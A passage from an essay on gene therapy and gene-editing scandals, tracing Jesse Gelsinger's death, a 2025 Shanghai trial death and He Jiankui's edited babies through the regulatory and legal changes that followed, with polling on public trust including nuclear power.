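The FDA stopped only some gene therapy trials in the United States, although people who retell the case often say that all of them came to a halt. When it closed the trials at Wilson's institute in January 2000, neither it nor the office that then oversaw the protection of research subjects tried to stop the rest of Penn's clinical research. Elsewhere the FDA acted trial by trial. California Healthline reported that it placed holds on two liver cancer trials run by the drug company Schering-Plough, which used methods similar to Penn's. The FDA also halted the blood vessel experiments.

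A working group of the RAC reviewed data from over 70 adenovirus trials with more than 1,200 participants and advised that research with these vectors continue, but with greater caution. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000) shows that trials had not stopped by the full committee's next meeting, from 8 to 10 March. Members met to discuss seven proposed trials, including one for 240 patients with head and neck cancer. On the last afternoon, a member of the public proposed a moratorium on some trials using viral vectors.

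The mistaken version probably survives because the field did shrink for other reasons, as investors and researchers moved away. But the difference matters for any comparison with 1974, when Berg's committee asked for a pause because nobody had data on the hazard. In 2000 regulators had data on more than a thousand people, and they used it to separate the trials that worried them from those that did not.

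### What the government and the university changed

The measures came in over five years:

| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 1999 | FDA and NIH | The FDA begins passing adverse event reports to the NIH every week |
| January 2000 | FDA | Closes all trials at Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy |
| 7 March 2000 | Department of Health and Human Services | Sponsors must routinely give the FDA a plan for monitoring each trial; researchers will share results at a series of public safety symposia |
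| May 2000 | Penn | The institute gives up clinical trials; it closes in 2002 |
| 2000–2001 | Department of Health and Human Services; FDA | New offices for protecting research subjects and for good clinical practice |
| November 2000 | Penn and the Gelsinger family | Settle the family's lawsuit for an undisclosed sum |
| April 2003 | Penn | Bars researchers from testing treatments in which they have a significant financial interest, with exceptions |
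| March 2004 | NIH and FDA | Open an online database of gene therapy trials, through which researchers can also report adverse events |
| February 2005 | Department of Justice | Reaches civil settlements with Penn, Children's National Medical Center, Wilson and two colleagues |

Most of these steps enforced duties that researchers already had. Penn's team had to stop at grade III toxicity, and researchers across the country had to report serious events, but nobody was checking that they did. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, said in March 2000 that his commission had heard "again and again" that nobody followed what happened to patients once a trial was approved. The monitoring plans addressed that complaint because the FDA committed to checking that sponsors carried them out. The safety symposia addressed a related problem, which was that a team that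 saw liver damage in its own patients could not tell whether other teams were seeing it too.

The response to problems with consent and conflicts of interest was milder. The RAC recommended better consent documents. An outside panel appointed by Penn's president urged the university to ensure that researchers obtained consent properly, and thought that owning shares in a trial's sponsor might be unwise even if it had no practical effect. Medical schools and the gene therapists' professional society revised their policies. But the Department of Health and Human Services did not issue guidance on researchers' financial interests until 2004, and then it only asked institutions to consider the problem. David Blumenthal, whom Steinbrook quotes, pointed out that the guidance had no regulatory authority.

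The 2005 settlements resolved government allegations that the researchers and their institutions had made false statements in grant applications, progress reports and submissions to the FDA, and had not obtained proper consent. The settlements were not based on a finding that anyone had caused Gelsinger's death, and nobody admitted wrongdoing. Penn paid $517,496 and Children's National Medical Center, where one of the lead investigators worked, paid $514,622. (Distillations gives Penn's payment as $514,000, perhaps by confusing the two.)

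Wilson's case had gone on the longest. In November 2000 the FDA had taken the unusual step of starting proceedings to disqualify him from testing experimental drugs on people, citing six violations. He answered that he had delegated much of the work with patients. The agency rejected this in 2002, telling him he had been "the responsible leader" of the team. Under the settlement, the FDA dropped the proceedings, and he agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial or do unrestricted research on people until February 2010. He also had to lecture and write about the lessons of the case. He had done no research on human subjects since January 2000, so in all he went ten years without doing unrestricted research on people. He kept his laboratory and his post at Penn throughout.

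### Penn's defence, and whether participants became safer

Penn admitted mistakes but never accepted that they had killed Gelsinger. In October 2003 the spokeswoman for its medical school wrote that the death was "simply not foreseeable based on informed medical judgment" and the science of the time. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Monkeys given his dose had only minor symptoms, none of the 17 people treated before him had a life-threatening reaction, and the RAC, the FDA and two hospitals' review boards had all approved the trial. Wilson denied that the hope of profit had influenced any clinical decision, and Penn stressed that Wilson had not recruited, treated or obtained consent from any patient.

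But the argument that nobody could have foreseen Gelsinger's reaction is a poor answer to the most serious findings. Trial rules set a minimum for liver function and require a halt after severe toxicity because nobody can foresee every reaction. The researchers wrote those limits into their own protocol and then broke them. Penn's account of Wilson's role is also narrow. He helped design the trial and the vector, took part in the animal work and the analysis of the results, and was the trial's legal sponsor.

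Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, defended the doctors for nearly three months while reporters exposed the trial's flaws. In December 1999 he attended the RAC's three-day meeting on his son's death and learned that the treatment had never worked in a human. He had understood from the researchers that it was working. Before the meeting ended, he told the researchers and the federal officials that he would be seeing a lawyer. The family sued the following September, and the defendants settled within about two months. Public review mattered here because it gave the family information that the researchers had not, an effect its designers may not have planned.

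In 2008 Paul Gelsinger and the bioethicist Adil Shamoo concluded in the *Hastings Center Report* that research subjects were no safer than they had been eight years before. Steinbrook set out much of the evidence at about the same time. By 2007 Congress had passed no law to improve the protection of participants, and federal agencies had issued no new regulations. People in privately funded studies of anything other than a drug or medical device still had no right to the federal protections, a gap that the National Bioethics Advisory Commission had called "ethically indefensible" in 2001.

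However, the Penn office that supports its review boards had grown from 5 to 23 full-time staff, and other universities with similar troubles had also spent much more on oversight. Steinbrook concluded that there was no way to know whether participants were safer, which seems better supported than concluding that they were not. Measuring a change would require knowing how often trials had harmed people before 1999, and researchers had kept most of that information from the NIH. An increase in reports afterwards could mean that trials were harming more people or that researchers were reporting harm more honestly.

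### A child's death in Shanghai

In March 2025, a quarter of a century after Gelsinger's death, a six-year-old girl died at Shanghai's Xinhua Hospital. She had a mild case of Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, which slows speech and learning but does not usually shorten life. In July 2023 her family had asked Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at the Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, to make a therapy specifically for her. He proposed to correct the single wrong letter in her DNA with a base editor, a form of CRISPR that changes one letter without cutting both strands. Her parents put up $860,000, according to *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026), a joint investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, a publication that tracks scientific misconduct.

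According to *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* (Palmgren, 2026), the gene editor was too large to fit in one virus, so the team split it between two, and a brain cell had to take in both for the treatment to work. On 24 March a doctor injected trillions of virus particles into the patient's spinal fluid. She died seven days later of thrombotic microangiopathy, an immune reaction in which clots form in the small blood vessels. The hospital's ethics board judged her death "definitely related" to the treatment.

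Both patients had an illness that was mild or controlled by treatment, and both died of an immune reaction to a large dose of virus. Gelsinger had volunteered to help others, whereas this girl's parents believed they were paying to help her. She was also the trial's only participant and the first person to receive her vector. Seventeen people had received the Pennsylvania vector before Gelsinger, most at lower doses.

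**Animal warnings.** The Shanghai team had a stronger warning than the Penn team. All four monkeys in its toxicology study suffered moderate to severe liver damage, and one also had kidney damage. At Penn, the severe reactions had occurred only far above the human dose. The timing also differed, because Shanghai's ethics committee approved the trial in January 2025, a month before the toxicology results came in, according to Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds*. The team then had several weeks in which it could have gone back to the committee. The parents did hear about the animal results, but they said the scientists seemed unconcerned. They also said nobody on the team had ever discussed the possibility of death with them, which the Penn researchers had at least included in their consent form.

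Penn's researchers told the NIH about Gelsinger's death immediately, and the country knew within two weeks. When a girl died in a gene-editing trial in Shanghai, some officials knew, but they did not make the death public, and nobody updated the trial's entry in the international register. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026, CNN) reports that a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600 in September 2025 for poor oversight of the trial and for not registering it as commercially sponsored. The editors of *Nature*, which published the team's animal research in February 2026, said nobody had told them of a human trial. The girl's parents complained to the university and asked for a retraction, but the university took no action until journalists published the story on 23 July.

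The American system did not reliably get researchers to report problems. They had not told the NIH about 652 serious events before 1999, though they did report Gelsinger's death. The system's advantage was that once the NIH had been told, it could question every other team and had a committee that met in public.

**Sanctions.** Before the press reports, the consequences in Shanghai were the fine and a verbal counselling session for the doctor who had given the injection. The city's investigators announced their findings less than four months after the reports (Yuan and Gong, 2026, *Shanghai Announces the Results of Its Investigation*, Xinhua). Qiu and a colleague lost their jobs, became ineligible for government research projects for five years, and were listed in a national database of serious research misconduct. The investigators found no fabricated data, but they faulted the scientific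 review, the ethics review and the consent process. They also found that staff had accepted money and goods worth about 1.06 million yuan (about $150,000) from the girl's family, which have since been returned or handed in.

Wilson, by comparison, waited five years for an outcome and was never dismissed. He could contest the allegations in writing, and the FDA had to publish detailed reasons for rejecting his defence. The Shanghai penalties were faster and harsher on individuals, but they are hard to credit to the oversight system because the authorities had already dealt with the same death once and settled for a small fine.

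The conflict of interest also differed from the one at Penn, where a company had paid for research in which its founder had a stake. In Shanghai, a patient's family had paid for the treatment, partly through Qiu's company. Chinese law forbids charging patients for unproven therapies, and Qiu told the parents that they were paying the company, which then paid for the procedure.

### Do lessons cross borders?

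The scientific lesson was available to the team in Shanghai. Its vectors were adeno-associated viruses, which Wilson had turned to after Gelsinger's death because they seemed safer. In 2018 he published a warning that high doses had damaged the livers and nerves of animals. By 2025 doctors in the United States often gave strong immune-suppressing drugs with such treatments, according to Live Science, whereas the girl received a steroid. Steven Gray, who develops viruses for gene therapy at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, told Borrell that the treatment "shouldn't have gone to trial".

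Chinese specialists did not dispute the ethics either, and they asked for the same things an American reformer would have asked for in 2000. The bioethicist Renzong Qiu argued in *The M Case* (2026) that scientific or social interests should never override those of a research participant, and the Chinese Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for sound animal evidence and prompt reporting of serious adverse events.

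In the United States every gene therapy trial needs the FDA's permission, but in China doctors at major hospitals could test some new therapies after a local review, without approval from anyone outside the hospital. According to an analysis that McCarthy cites, more than 30,000 people had enrolled in such trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015, about twice as many as in trials under the national regulator. National review would not have guaranteed safety, since Gelsinger's trial had passed it. But a regulator with the toxicology report could have stopped the injection, and a duty to report the death nationally would have made it much harder to keep quiet.

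China has since introduced much of this. Rules that took effect in May 2026 set up a national framework for trials initiated by doctors, restrict them to top-tier hospitals and require the reporting of adverse reactions. The rules took effect two months before the girl's death became public, so they cannot have been a response to the outcry. Calvin Ho of Monash University told CNN that it would be speculation to say whether the rules would have saved her. Shanghai responded to the case by ordering inspections of similar research in the city.

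As in 1999, one death brought others to light. Journalists and the public soon learned of two more, in trials of therapies from Huidagene Therapeutics and RiboX Therapeutics, The Straits Times reported. In August, two US lawmakers cited all three deaths when they urged the FDA to examine trial data from China more closely. FDA scrutiny gives companies that hope to sell a treatment in America a reason to meet American standards, but it has little influence over a single-patient trial that was paid for by the patient's parents and didn't need the FDA's permission.

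## From scandal to criminal law: the gene-edited babies

### What He Jiankui did

The researchers in Shanghai had their hospital's approval for the trial in which the six-year-old girl died. Eight years earlier, He Jiankui had used a forged approval to recruit couples for an experiment that Chinese rules already prohibited.

Investigators in Guangdong province announced their preliminary findings on 21 January 2019. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), He Jiankui started the project in June 2016, raised the money himself and assembled a team that included overseas members. The experiments ran from March 2017 to November 2018. China does not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction, so He Jiankui had others take the volunteers' blood tests for them. Of the eight couples, one dropped out, five did not conceive, and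 two did. One woman gave birth to the twins, Lulu and Nana, and the other was still pregnant with the third gene-edited baby when the investigators reported.

He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the gene *CCR5*. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* quotes his account of the procedure, in which the team put the husband's sperm into the eggs and then added "a little bit of protein and instructions for a gene surgery". The protein was the enzyme that cuts DNA, and the instructions were the RNA that guides it. A newly fertilised egg is a single cell, so if the edit works at once, every later cell inherits it.

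He Jiankui kept the work secret until MIT Technology Review disclosed it in November 2018, and parts of it are still unclear. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* lists these as the laboratory procedures, the links to companies, and the support he had from institutions and from scientists in contact with him. The Guangdong investigators said he organised the research on his own, which also cleared the institutions around him.

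### The medical objections

The embryos had no disease to correct, and standard fertility treatment could already have protected them from the fathers' HIV. But China banned fertility treatment for people with HIV, so these couples could not lawfully get it at home, which probably made them easier to recruit. Still, they needed a clinic that would treat them, and editing the embryos' DNA did not provide one.

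The editing also did not work as planned. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, but researchers cannot control how the cell repairs the cut. The twin who kept a normal copy of *CCR5* could still make the receptor, so she was exposed to the risks of editing but gained little of the intended protection.

An edit can also reach only some of an embryo's cells. The embryo is then a mosaic, with different versions of the gene in different cells. If some of a child's white blood cells still carry the receptor, HIV can enter them. Mosaicism also makes an embryo hard to check before implantation, because a clinic can test only a few cells and the rest may differ.

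According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, the Chinese scientists who denounced the work stressed that CRISPR's accuracy was uncertain and that it might cut in the wrong places. Later research showed that a cut in the right place could be just as harmful. In 2020 Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, and his colleagues tried to correct a mutation that causes hereditary blindness. As Zimmer (2026) recounts in the New York Times, they fertilised healthy eggs with sperm carrying the mutation, cut the faulty copy of the gene, and hoped the embryos would repair it using the healthy copy as a guide. The repair failed in about half of the embryos. Some lost long stretches of DNA, and others lost the entire chromosome. This result was not available to He Jiankui when he implanted his embryos, or to his critics in 2018.

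None of this counted against *CCR5* as a target. In 2019 Deng Hongkui of Peking University and his colleagues reported using CRISPR to disable the same gene as part of a treatment for leukaemia, but they edited blood stem cells, so the patient's descendants could not inherit the changes. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) note in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the work brought Deng recognition.

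### A ban with almost no penalty

Since the early 2000s, Chinese ministries had allowed researchers to edit embryos in the laboratory but not to implant them. The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) sets out the two main sets of rules. Ethics guidelines from 2003 let researchers keep a genetically modified embryo alive for no more than 14 days, and Article 6 prohibited implanting human blastulas (embryos a few days old) obtained and used in research into a human or animal. The Health Ministry's 2001 measures on assisted reproduction required clinics to follow technical standards that ruled out genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction.

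Officials could do little to anyone who ignored these rules. The 2003 guidelines set no penalties. Under the 2001 measures, officials could fine a medical institution up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) and discipline the people responsible. The measures also mentioned prosecution under the Criminal Law, but that law did not specifically outlaw creating gene-edited babies.

Zou and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to ministries having issued most of these policies as administrative regulations, which usually punished violations with a warning or a notice of criticism. Three agencies shared oversight of human genome editing, and none led. Ethics committee members often held other posts in the same institution and had no relevant training, and nobody clearly supervised their reviews. Better-trained committees alone would not have stopped He Jiankui, though, because a forged certificate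 works unless someone checks it with the committee that supposedly signed it.

Chinese ethicists had also discussed where the limit should lie. In 2015 Huang Junjiu of Sun Yat-sen University led the first team to edit human embryos, using non-viable ones that hospitals had discarded. Many Western scientists still condemned the work. Renzong Qiu, the bioethicist who later wrote about the Shanghai death, defended it and argued that scientists should be free to edit embryos in the laboratory but not to make babies from them. Later that year, the first international summit on human gene editing took much the same position. Its organising committee included experts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

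### The investigation and the trial

The Guangdong investigators reported within two months of the disclosure and said they would refer anyone suspected of a crime to the police. The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) condemned the work as a severe violation of China's laws, regulations and ethics.

Prosecutors still needed a crime to charge, and they used Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes practising medicine without a licence. Two men from medical institutes in Guangdong, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, stood trial with He Jiankui, and all three pleaded guilty, as Xinhua reported. The court sentenced Zhang to two years in prison and fined him 1 million yuan. It gave Qin an 18-month suspended sentence and fined him 500,000 yuan.

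The judges said the three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", but the conviction depended on their having no medical licence. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against a licensed fertility doctor who had edited and implanted the same embryos. In the same Xinhua report, Zhou Qi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for better laws and heavier punishment.

### How the ban became a crime

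By then legislators had already put gene editing into the draft of China's new Civil Code. Caixin's *Lawmakers Mull Tighter Controls on Human DNA Experiments* (2019) reports that they had been discussing the code since 2014 and received the first draft of its section on personality rights, which concerns human dignity, in August 2018, three months before the scandal. Clauses on editing human genes and embryos first appeared at the second reading, in April 2019, according to a chronology in China Daily. In August 2019 legislators added that gene editing must not endanger the public interest. The code passed in May 2020, but its clauses on gene editing set only general duties, and prosecutors could not have used them alone to imprison anyone.

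The eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law introduced the prison terms. The legislature's standing committee received the draft in June 2020 and adopted it on 26 December, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*. The amendment's official Chinese text adds Article 336-1, which makes it a crime to implant "gene-edited or cloned human embryos" in a human or animal body, or edited or cloned animal embryos in a human body. A court can impose up to three years in prison and a fine where "the circumstances are serious", and three to seven years and a fine where they are "especially serious".

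Under the new article, it no longer matters whether the accused is a doctor. Prosecutors must show that the circumstances were serious, a term the article does not define, but they do not need to show that a child was born or that anyone was harmed. Researchers who edit embryos but never implant them commit no crime under the article.

BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* called the change "retrospective legislation" that justified jailing He Jiankui. That is only loosely true, because the new law took effect on 1 March 2021, more than a year after the court convicted him under the old offence.

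Supervision of trials changed much more slowly. In February 2019 the health authorities published a draft regulation on the clinical use of new biomedical technologies. It expressly covered procedures on human eggs, sperm and embryos followed by implantation. The government did not issue the final version, the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), until 28 September 2025, six months after the girl's death in Shanghai.

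Meanwhile, in 2023 the government widened its rules on the ethical review of medical research to deal more directly with gene editing. A July 2024 guideline dealt only with genome editing and described any clinical research on germline editing as "irresponsible and not allowed", as translated in Caixin's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024). The guideline would allow such research to be considered only after scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was a broad social consensus. The organisers of the 2015 summit had set almost the same conditions. Even so, Zou and colleagues find the guideline's tone more supportive of scientific innovation than that of earlier Chinese policies.

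### Did the scandal cause the laws?

Most Chinese commentators think the scandal led to the legal changes. Yang Lixin, a law professor at Renmin University, said legislators had added the Civil Code's rules because of He Jiankui's experiment, according to China Daily (2020). In *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, Li (2026) calls the scandal a turning point in China's use of criminal law in this area. The dates only partly support this view.

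| Measure | Position before November 2018 | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation on human genetic resources | The science ministry had submitted a draft in January 2016 | Issued in May 2019 |
| Civil Code | Under discussion since 2014; the clauses on gene editing came only in April 2019 | Adopted in May 2020 |
| Criminal Law, Article 336-1 | No such crime in the Criminal Law | In force from March 2021 |
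| Regulation on new biomedical technologies | Unclear; a draft appeared three months after the scandal | Issued in September 2025 |
| Ethics guideline on genome editing | Only the general guidelines of 2003 on embryo research | Published in July 2024 |

The genetic resources regulation mainly concerns who may collect and export Chinese genetic material. It would very probably have passed without the scandal, which at most sped it up. The Civil Code would also have passed, but probably with weaker clauses on gene editing or none.

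The new crime is the change that the scandal most likely caused. Officials had left the ban on implantation without a serious penalty for fifteen years, and they created one within about two years of learning that somebody had broken it. Other factors also contributed. The amendment has 48 items, on subjects as varied as fake medicines and objects thrown from tall buildings, so legislators could add the crime to a bill they were preparing anyway. The amendment was also on a special plan for public health legislation, drawn up during the Covid-19 pandemic. Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* (2020) interpreted the June draft as a sign that the legislature wanted heavier penalties to protect biosecurity in general.

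This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window unusually well. Legislators had a problem that everyone recognised, the wording of a ban that ministries had written years before, and two large bills in progress. The regulation on trials was less prepared, since officials still had to decide which hospitals could run trials and who would approve them. Attention persisted in the meantime. Zou and colleagues counted fewer than 10 Chinese academic articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in 2015, 205 in 2019, and still more than 150 in 2023.

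### A moratorium or a route to the clinic?

Outside China, scientists argued about what should replace the norm that He Jiankui had broken. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on making babies from edited embryos. Zhang and Charpentier had both helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool. The group wanted laboratory research on embryos to continue, along with the editing of body cells to treat disease.

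The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had already taken a different position. They thought trials were still too risky, but said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Neither side wanted a trial soon, but defining a route to the clinic presumes that scientists will one day use it, whereas a moratorium leaves open whether anyone should ever go ahead. Defining that route within days of the scandal could also look like a reward for He Jiankui. However, another declaration without penalties might not have stopped him, since he had ignored the first one.

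The replies to Lander's group divided along these lines. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, supported the moratorium. The heads of the American and British academies pointed instead to the international commission they were setting up, with members from ten countries. In its 2020 report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the commission saw value in the technique for avoiding genetic disease and made 11 recommendations on how it might be used in the clinic. He Jiankui's experiment would have failed to meet them at the outset, since HIV is an infection and the embryos had no genetic disease.

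The World Health Organization had appointed its own committee of 18 members. In 2021 the committee proposed ethical principles and ways for governments to cooperate, but governments did not have to adopt them. That year the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved research on edited babies from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Some observers thought the change prepared the way for allowing such research.

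In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members mostly work on treatments that alter body cells, and they have much to lose if a second scandal over embryos makes people suspicious of all gene editing.

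National laws matter more than any of these documents. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found that 70 had policies against making babies from edited embryos and none allowed it. Some of the others had no explicit prohibition, so a determined researcher could go there. Some researchers did want to go ahead, including Denis Rebrikov in Russia, who proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness but did not get the authorities' approval.

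### Japan's law of 2026

Japan was one of the countries whose rules carried no penalty. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, its guidelines prohibited researchers from implanting edited embryos, but violating them was not a crime, and they did not cover doctors at private hospitals who might offer editing as a treatment. The Science Council of Japan, the country's representative body of scientists, warned that if someone repeated the Chinese experiment in Japan, the editing "would not be punishable by law".

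Japan's government took years to act on this. In December 2025 an expert panel concluded that nobody could yet properly assess the risks of using edited embryos and that only legislation would make the guidelines effective, Science Japan reported. The cabinet approved a bill in April 2026, according to The Star's *Genome-editing of babies to be banned in Japan under govt-proposed Bill* (2026), and parliament passed it on 17 July. Anyone who implants an edited embryo in a human or animal womb faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026). The maximum prison term is three years longer than China's. The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

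Researchers in Japan, as in China, can still edit embryos in the laboratory. Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) described a plan that would require them to submit their proposals for screening and let the government order changes or stop the work. Criminal penalties would apply only to serious violations such as implantation.

*Debate Before Decree*, an article on Japanese policy, criticizes scientists and lawyers for calling for a universal ban almost by reflex after 2018, and for condemning the procedure even in principle. But Japan's law came more than seven years after the scandal. He Jiankui's case gave Japanese reformers their best example of what could go wrong, but it alone was evidently not enough to make the government act quickly. By 2025 the government had a more immediate reason to act, because companies had begun to announce that they wanted to edit embryos.

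### The companies and the new embryo experiments

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics. According to NPR (2025), it was the first company to say publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. Unlike He Jiankui, Tie wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". The company closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict" (Undark, 2026). She immediately started another, Origin Genomics, which promised in its launch statement to work only in the United States, to correct severe inherited diseases, and to have an independent IRB oversee the research. By September it was testing its methods on cells in New York, as Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*.

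Origin Genomics cannot go much further under current American rules. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to bar the FDA from considering trials that involve edited embryos, and a trial cannot start without FDA review. Unlike China and Japan, the United States has no national law that makes implanting an edited embryo a crime. The FDA restriction is older than the scandal, and Congress can end it by leaving it out of the next spending law. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might lead to a change.

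Another start-up, Preventive, has considered working abroad, and Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* names the United Arab Emirates as one possible location. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company is still doing preclinical research. The Science Council of Japan had already warned that rules in one country would not be enough, because people can cross borders.

In June 2026 Egli's group at Columbia reported editing human embryos with much less damage than in its 2020 experiment. The group used base editing, the form of CRISPR that the Shanghai team had used in its patient, and found no large deletions or abnormal chromosomes. It altered *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and genes for the form of haemoglobin that a fetus makes. The researchers chose these genes because scientists already knew them well. The embryos had no disease that the edits could have corrected.

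There were still serious problems. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, and the researchers think they would have to edit between five and twelve hours after fertilisation to prevent this. Embryos that received the editor as a ready-made protein survived, but those that received it as RNA stopped developing. Egli considers clinical use premature and thinks scientists could change perhaps three to five genes in one embryo, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that influence many human traits.

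Alexis Komor, who works on gene editing at the University of California, San Diego, said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team might have broken it. Any such agreement was loose, since Egli had edited embryos in 2020 and researchers in China had used base editing on them since 2017, at least once with an American collaborator. In the same month as the Columbia report, the University of Cambridge (2026) announced that its scientists had used base editing to study a gene that human embryos need for early development, with funding from the Wellcome charity and Britain's Medical Research Council. None of these teams used the embryos to start a pregnancy, which China and Japan have since made a crime.

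Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for fertility patients and also makes predictions about height and intelligence, will pay for the next stage of Egli's research, since the US government does not fund research on human embryos. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zimmer that screening embryos, as clinics already do, would be better for patients than trying "something that we can never truly de-risk". Nathan Treff of Nucleus, who co-authored the study, replied in effect that screening only identifies embryos to discard, whereas editing might let patients use some of them.

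Neither side can learn much from the only edited children known to exist. He Jiankui told the New York Times in January 2026 that they were "healthy, beautiful babies", but no independent doctor has evaluated them. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that some people still treat their births and the lack of reported problems since as showing that embryo editing is safe.

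## What happened to public trust

People who retell these cases often say that a scandal made the public lose trust in a field, but they can mean different attitudes by "trust". Approval of a technology means wanting people to develop or use it. Trust in scientists means believing that they are competent and honest. Trust in overseers means believing that regulators, ethics committees or governments would notice a problem and act on it.

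A person can approve of a treatment, trust the scientists developing it, or trust those who oversee them, without holding the other two attitudes. Someone may want a cure for an inherited disease and think most gene therapists are honest, yet doubt that anyone checks their work. Jesse Gelsinger's father at first defended his son's doctors, but he later criticized the overseers, complaining that research subjects were no safer. New safety data might raise approval of a treatment, but they would not resolve his complaint about oversight.

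### Genetics before and after the events

Few people outside biology had heard of recombinant DNA before July 1974, so pollsters had little reason to ask about it. The National Library of Medicine's claim that the scientists' caution calmed the public is a historical judgment, not a measured change in opinion.

Since 1973 the General Social Survey has asked American adults how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. About four in ten have usually answered "a great deal", including in the mid-1970s and around 2000. That share did not obviously change after the moratorium or Gelsinger's death. But the question covers all of science, so people could have lost confidence in gene therapists without changing the share much.

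In late 1986 the polling firm Louis Harris interviewed 1,273 adults for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. About two-thirds thought genetic engineering would make life better, and more than four in five approved of altering human cells to cure a fatal genetic disease. About half also thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to endanger people or the environment. The poll came twelve years after the moratorium and thirteen years before Gelsinger died, too far from either to measure its effect.

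After 1999, companies avoided the words "gene therapy", which shows that they expected the term to put off investors and patients. A more direct measure of trust would be whether people became less willing to join trials. Enrolment figures cannot show this, because the FDA closed some trials and investors left the field, so enrolment would have fallen even if people had been just as willing. A survey would have to ask similar people, before and after September 1999, whether they would join the same trial.

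The gene-edited babies are the easiest of the three cases to test, at least in the United States. Between 23 April and 6 May 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults about changing a baby's genetic characteristics. 72% thought it an appropriate use of medical technology if it treated a serious disease the baby would have at birth, and 60% if it reduced the risk of a serious disease later in life. About three weeks after the news from Shenzhen, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 1,067 adults. About seven in ten favoured gene editing to prevent a fatal or incurable inherited disease, and about two-thirds favoured it to reduce the risk of diseases such as cancer.

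The wording differed, so the slightly higher second figure is not evidence of a rise. Still, a collapse in approval would have been hard to miss, and there wasn't one. Americans could condemn He Jiankui and still want the technology he had misused. Their approval also had limits unrelated to him. In the Pew survey, about two-thirds thought it would go too far if developing the technique meant testing it on human embryos. The Chinese poll from just before the scandal gives a baseline for China, but American answers cannot show whether Chinese opinion changed afterward.

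### Nuclear power after three accidents

American pollsters have repeated some questions about nuclear power for decades, through the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). CBS News, often together with the *New York Times*, asked whether people approved of building more nuclear power plants:

| Date of poll | Approve | Timing |
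|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69% | Nearly two years before Three Mile Island |
| April 1979 | 46% | Shortly after Three Mile Island |
| 1986 | 34% | After Chernobyl |
| July 2008 | 57% | Twenty-two years after Chernobyl |
| March 2011 | 43% | Shortly after Fukushima |

Approval was 23 points lower just after Three Mile Island than in 1977, and lower again after Chernobyl. By 2008 it had recovered about two-thirds of the total loss. But these readings are far apart in time, so they do not show how much of each fall came before the accident.

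Gallup has polled more often, asking about 1,000 adults in March of most years since 2001 whether they favour nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity". In 2010, 62% did. The figure was 57% in 2011, when Gallup finished interviewing five days before the earthquake that caused the Fukushima accident, and 57% again in 2012. The whole five-point fall came before the accident, but anyone who had only the 2010 and 2012 results would probably have blamed Fukushima.

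CBS News found a drop in support for nuclear power after Fukushima and Gallup did not, but both can be right because they asked different questions at different times. CBS asked about new plants while the accident was still in the news, whereas Gallup waited a year and asked about nuclear energy in general. The shock may have worn off within months, or people who did not want new plants may have been content to keep the old ones. Gallup's figure fell later, to 44% in 2016, though there had been no new accident. Gallup's explanation was that cheap fuel had made people less worried about energy supplies. By 2025 support was back at 61%.

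All these questions measured approval. They leave open whether Americans who went off nuclear power blamed the engineers, the companies or the regulators.

### Opinion about AI in 2026

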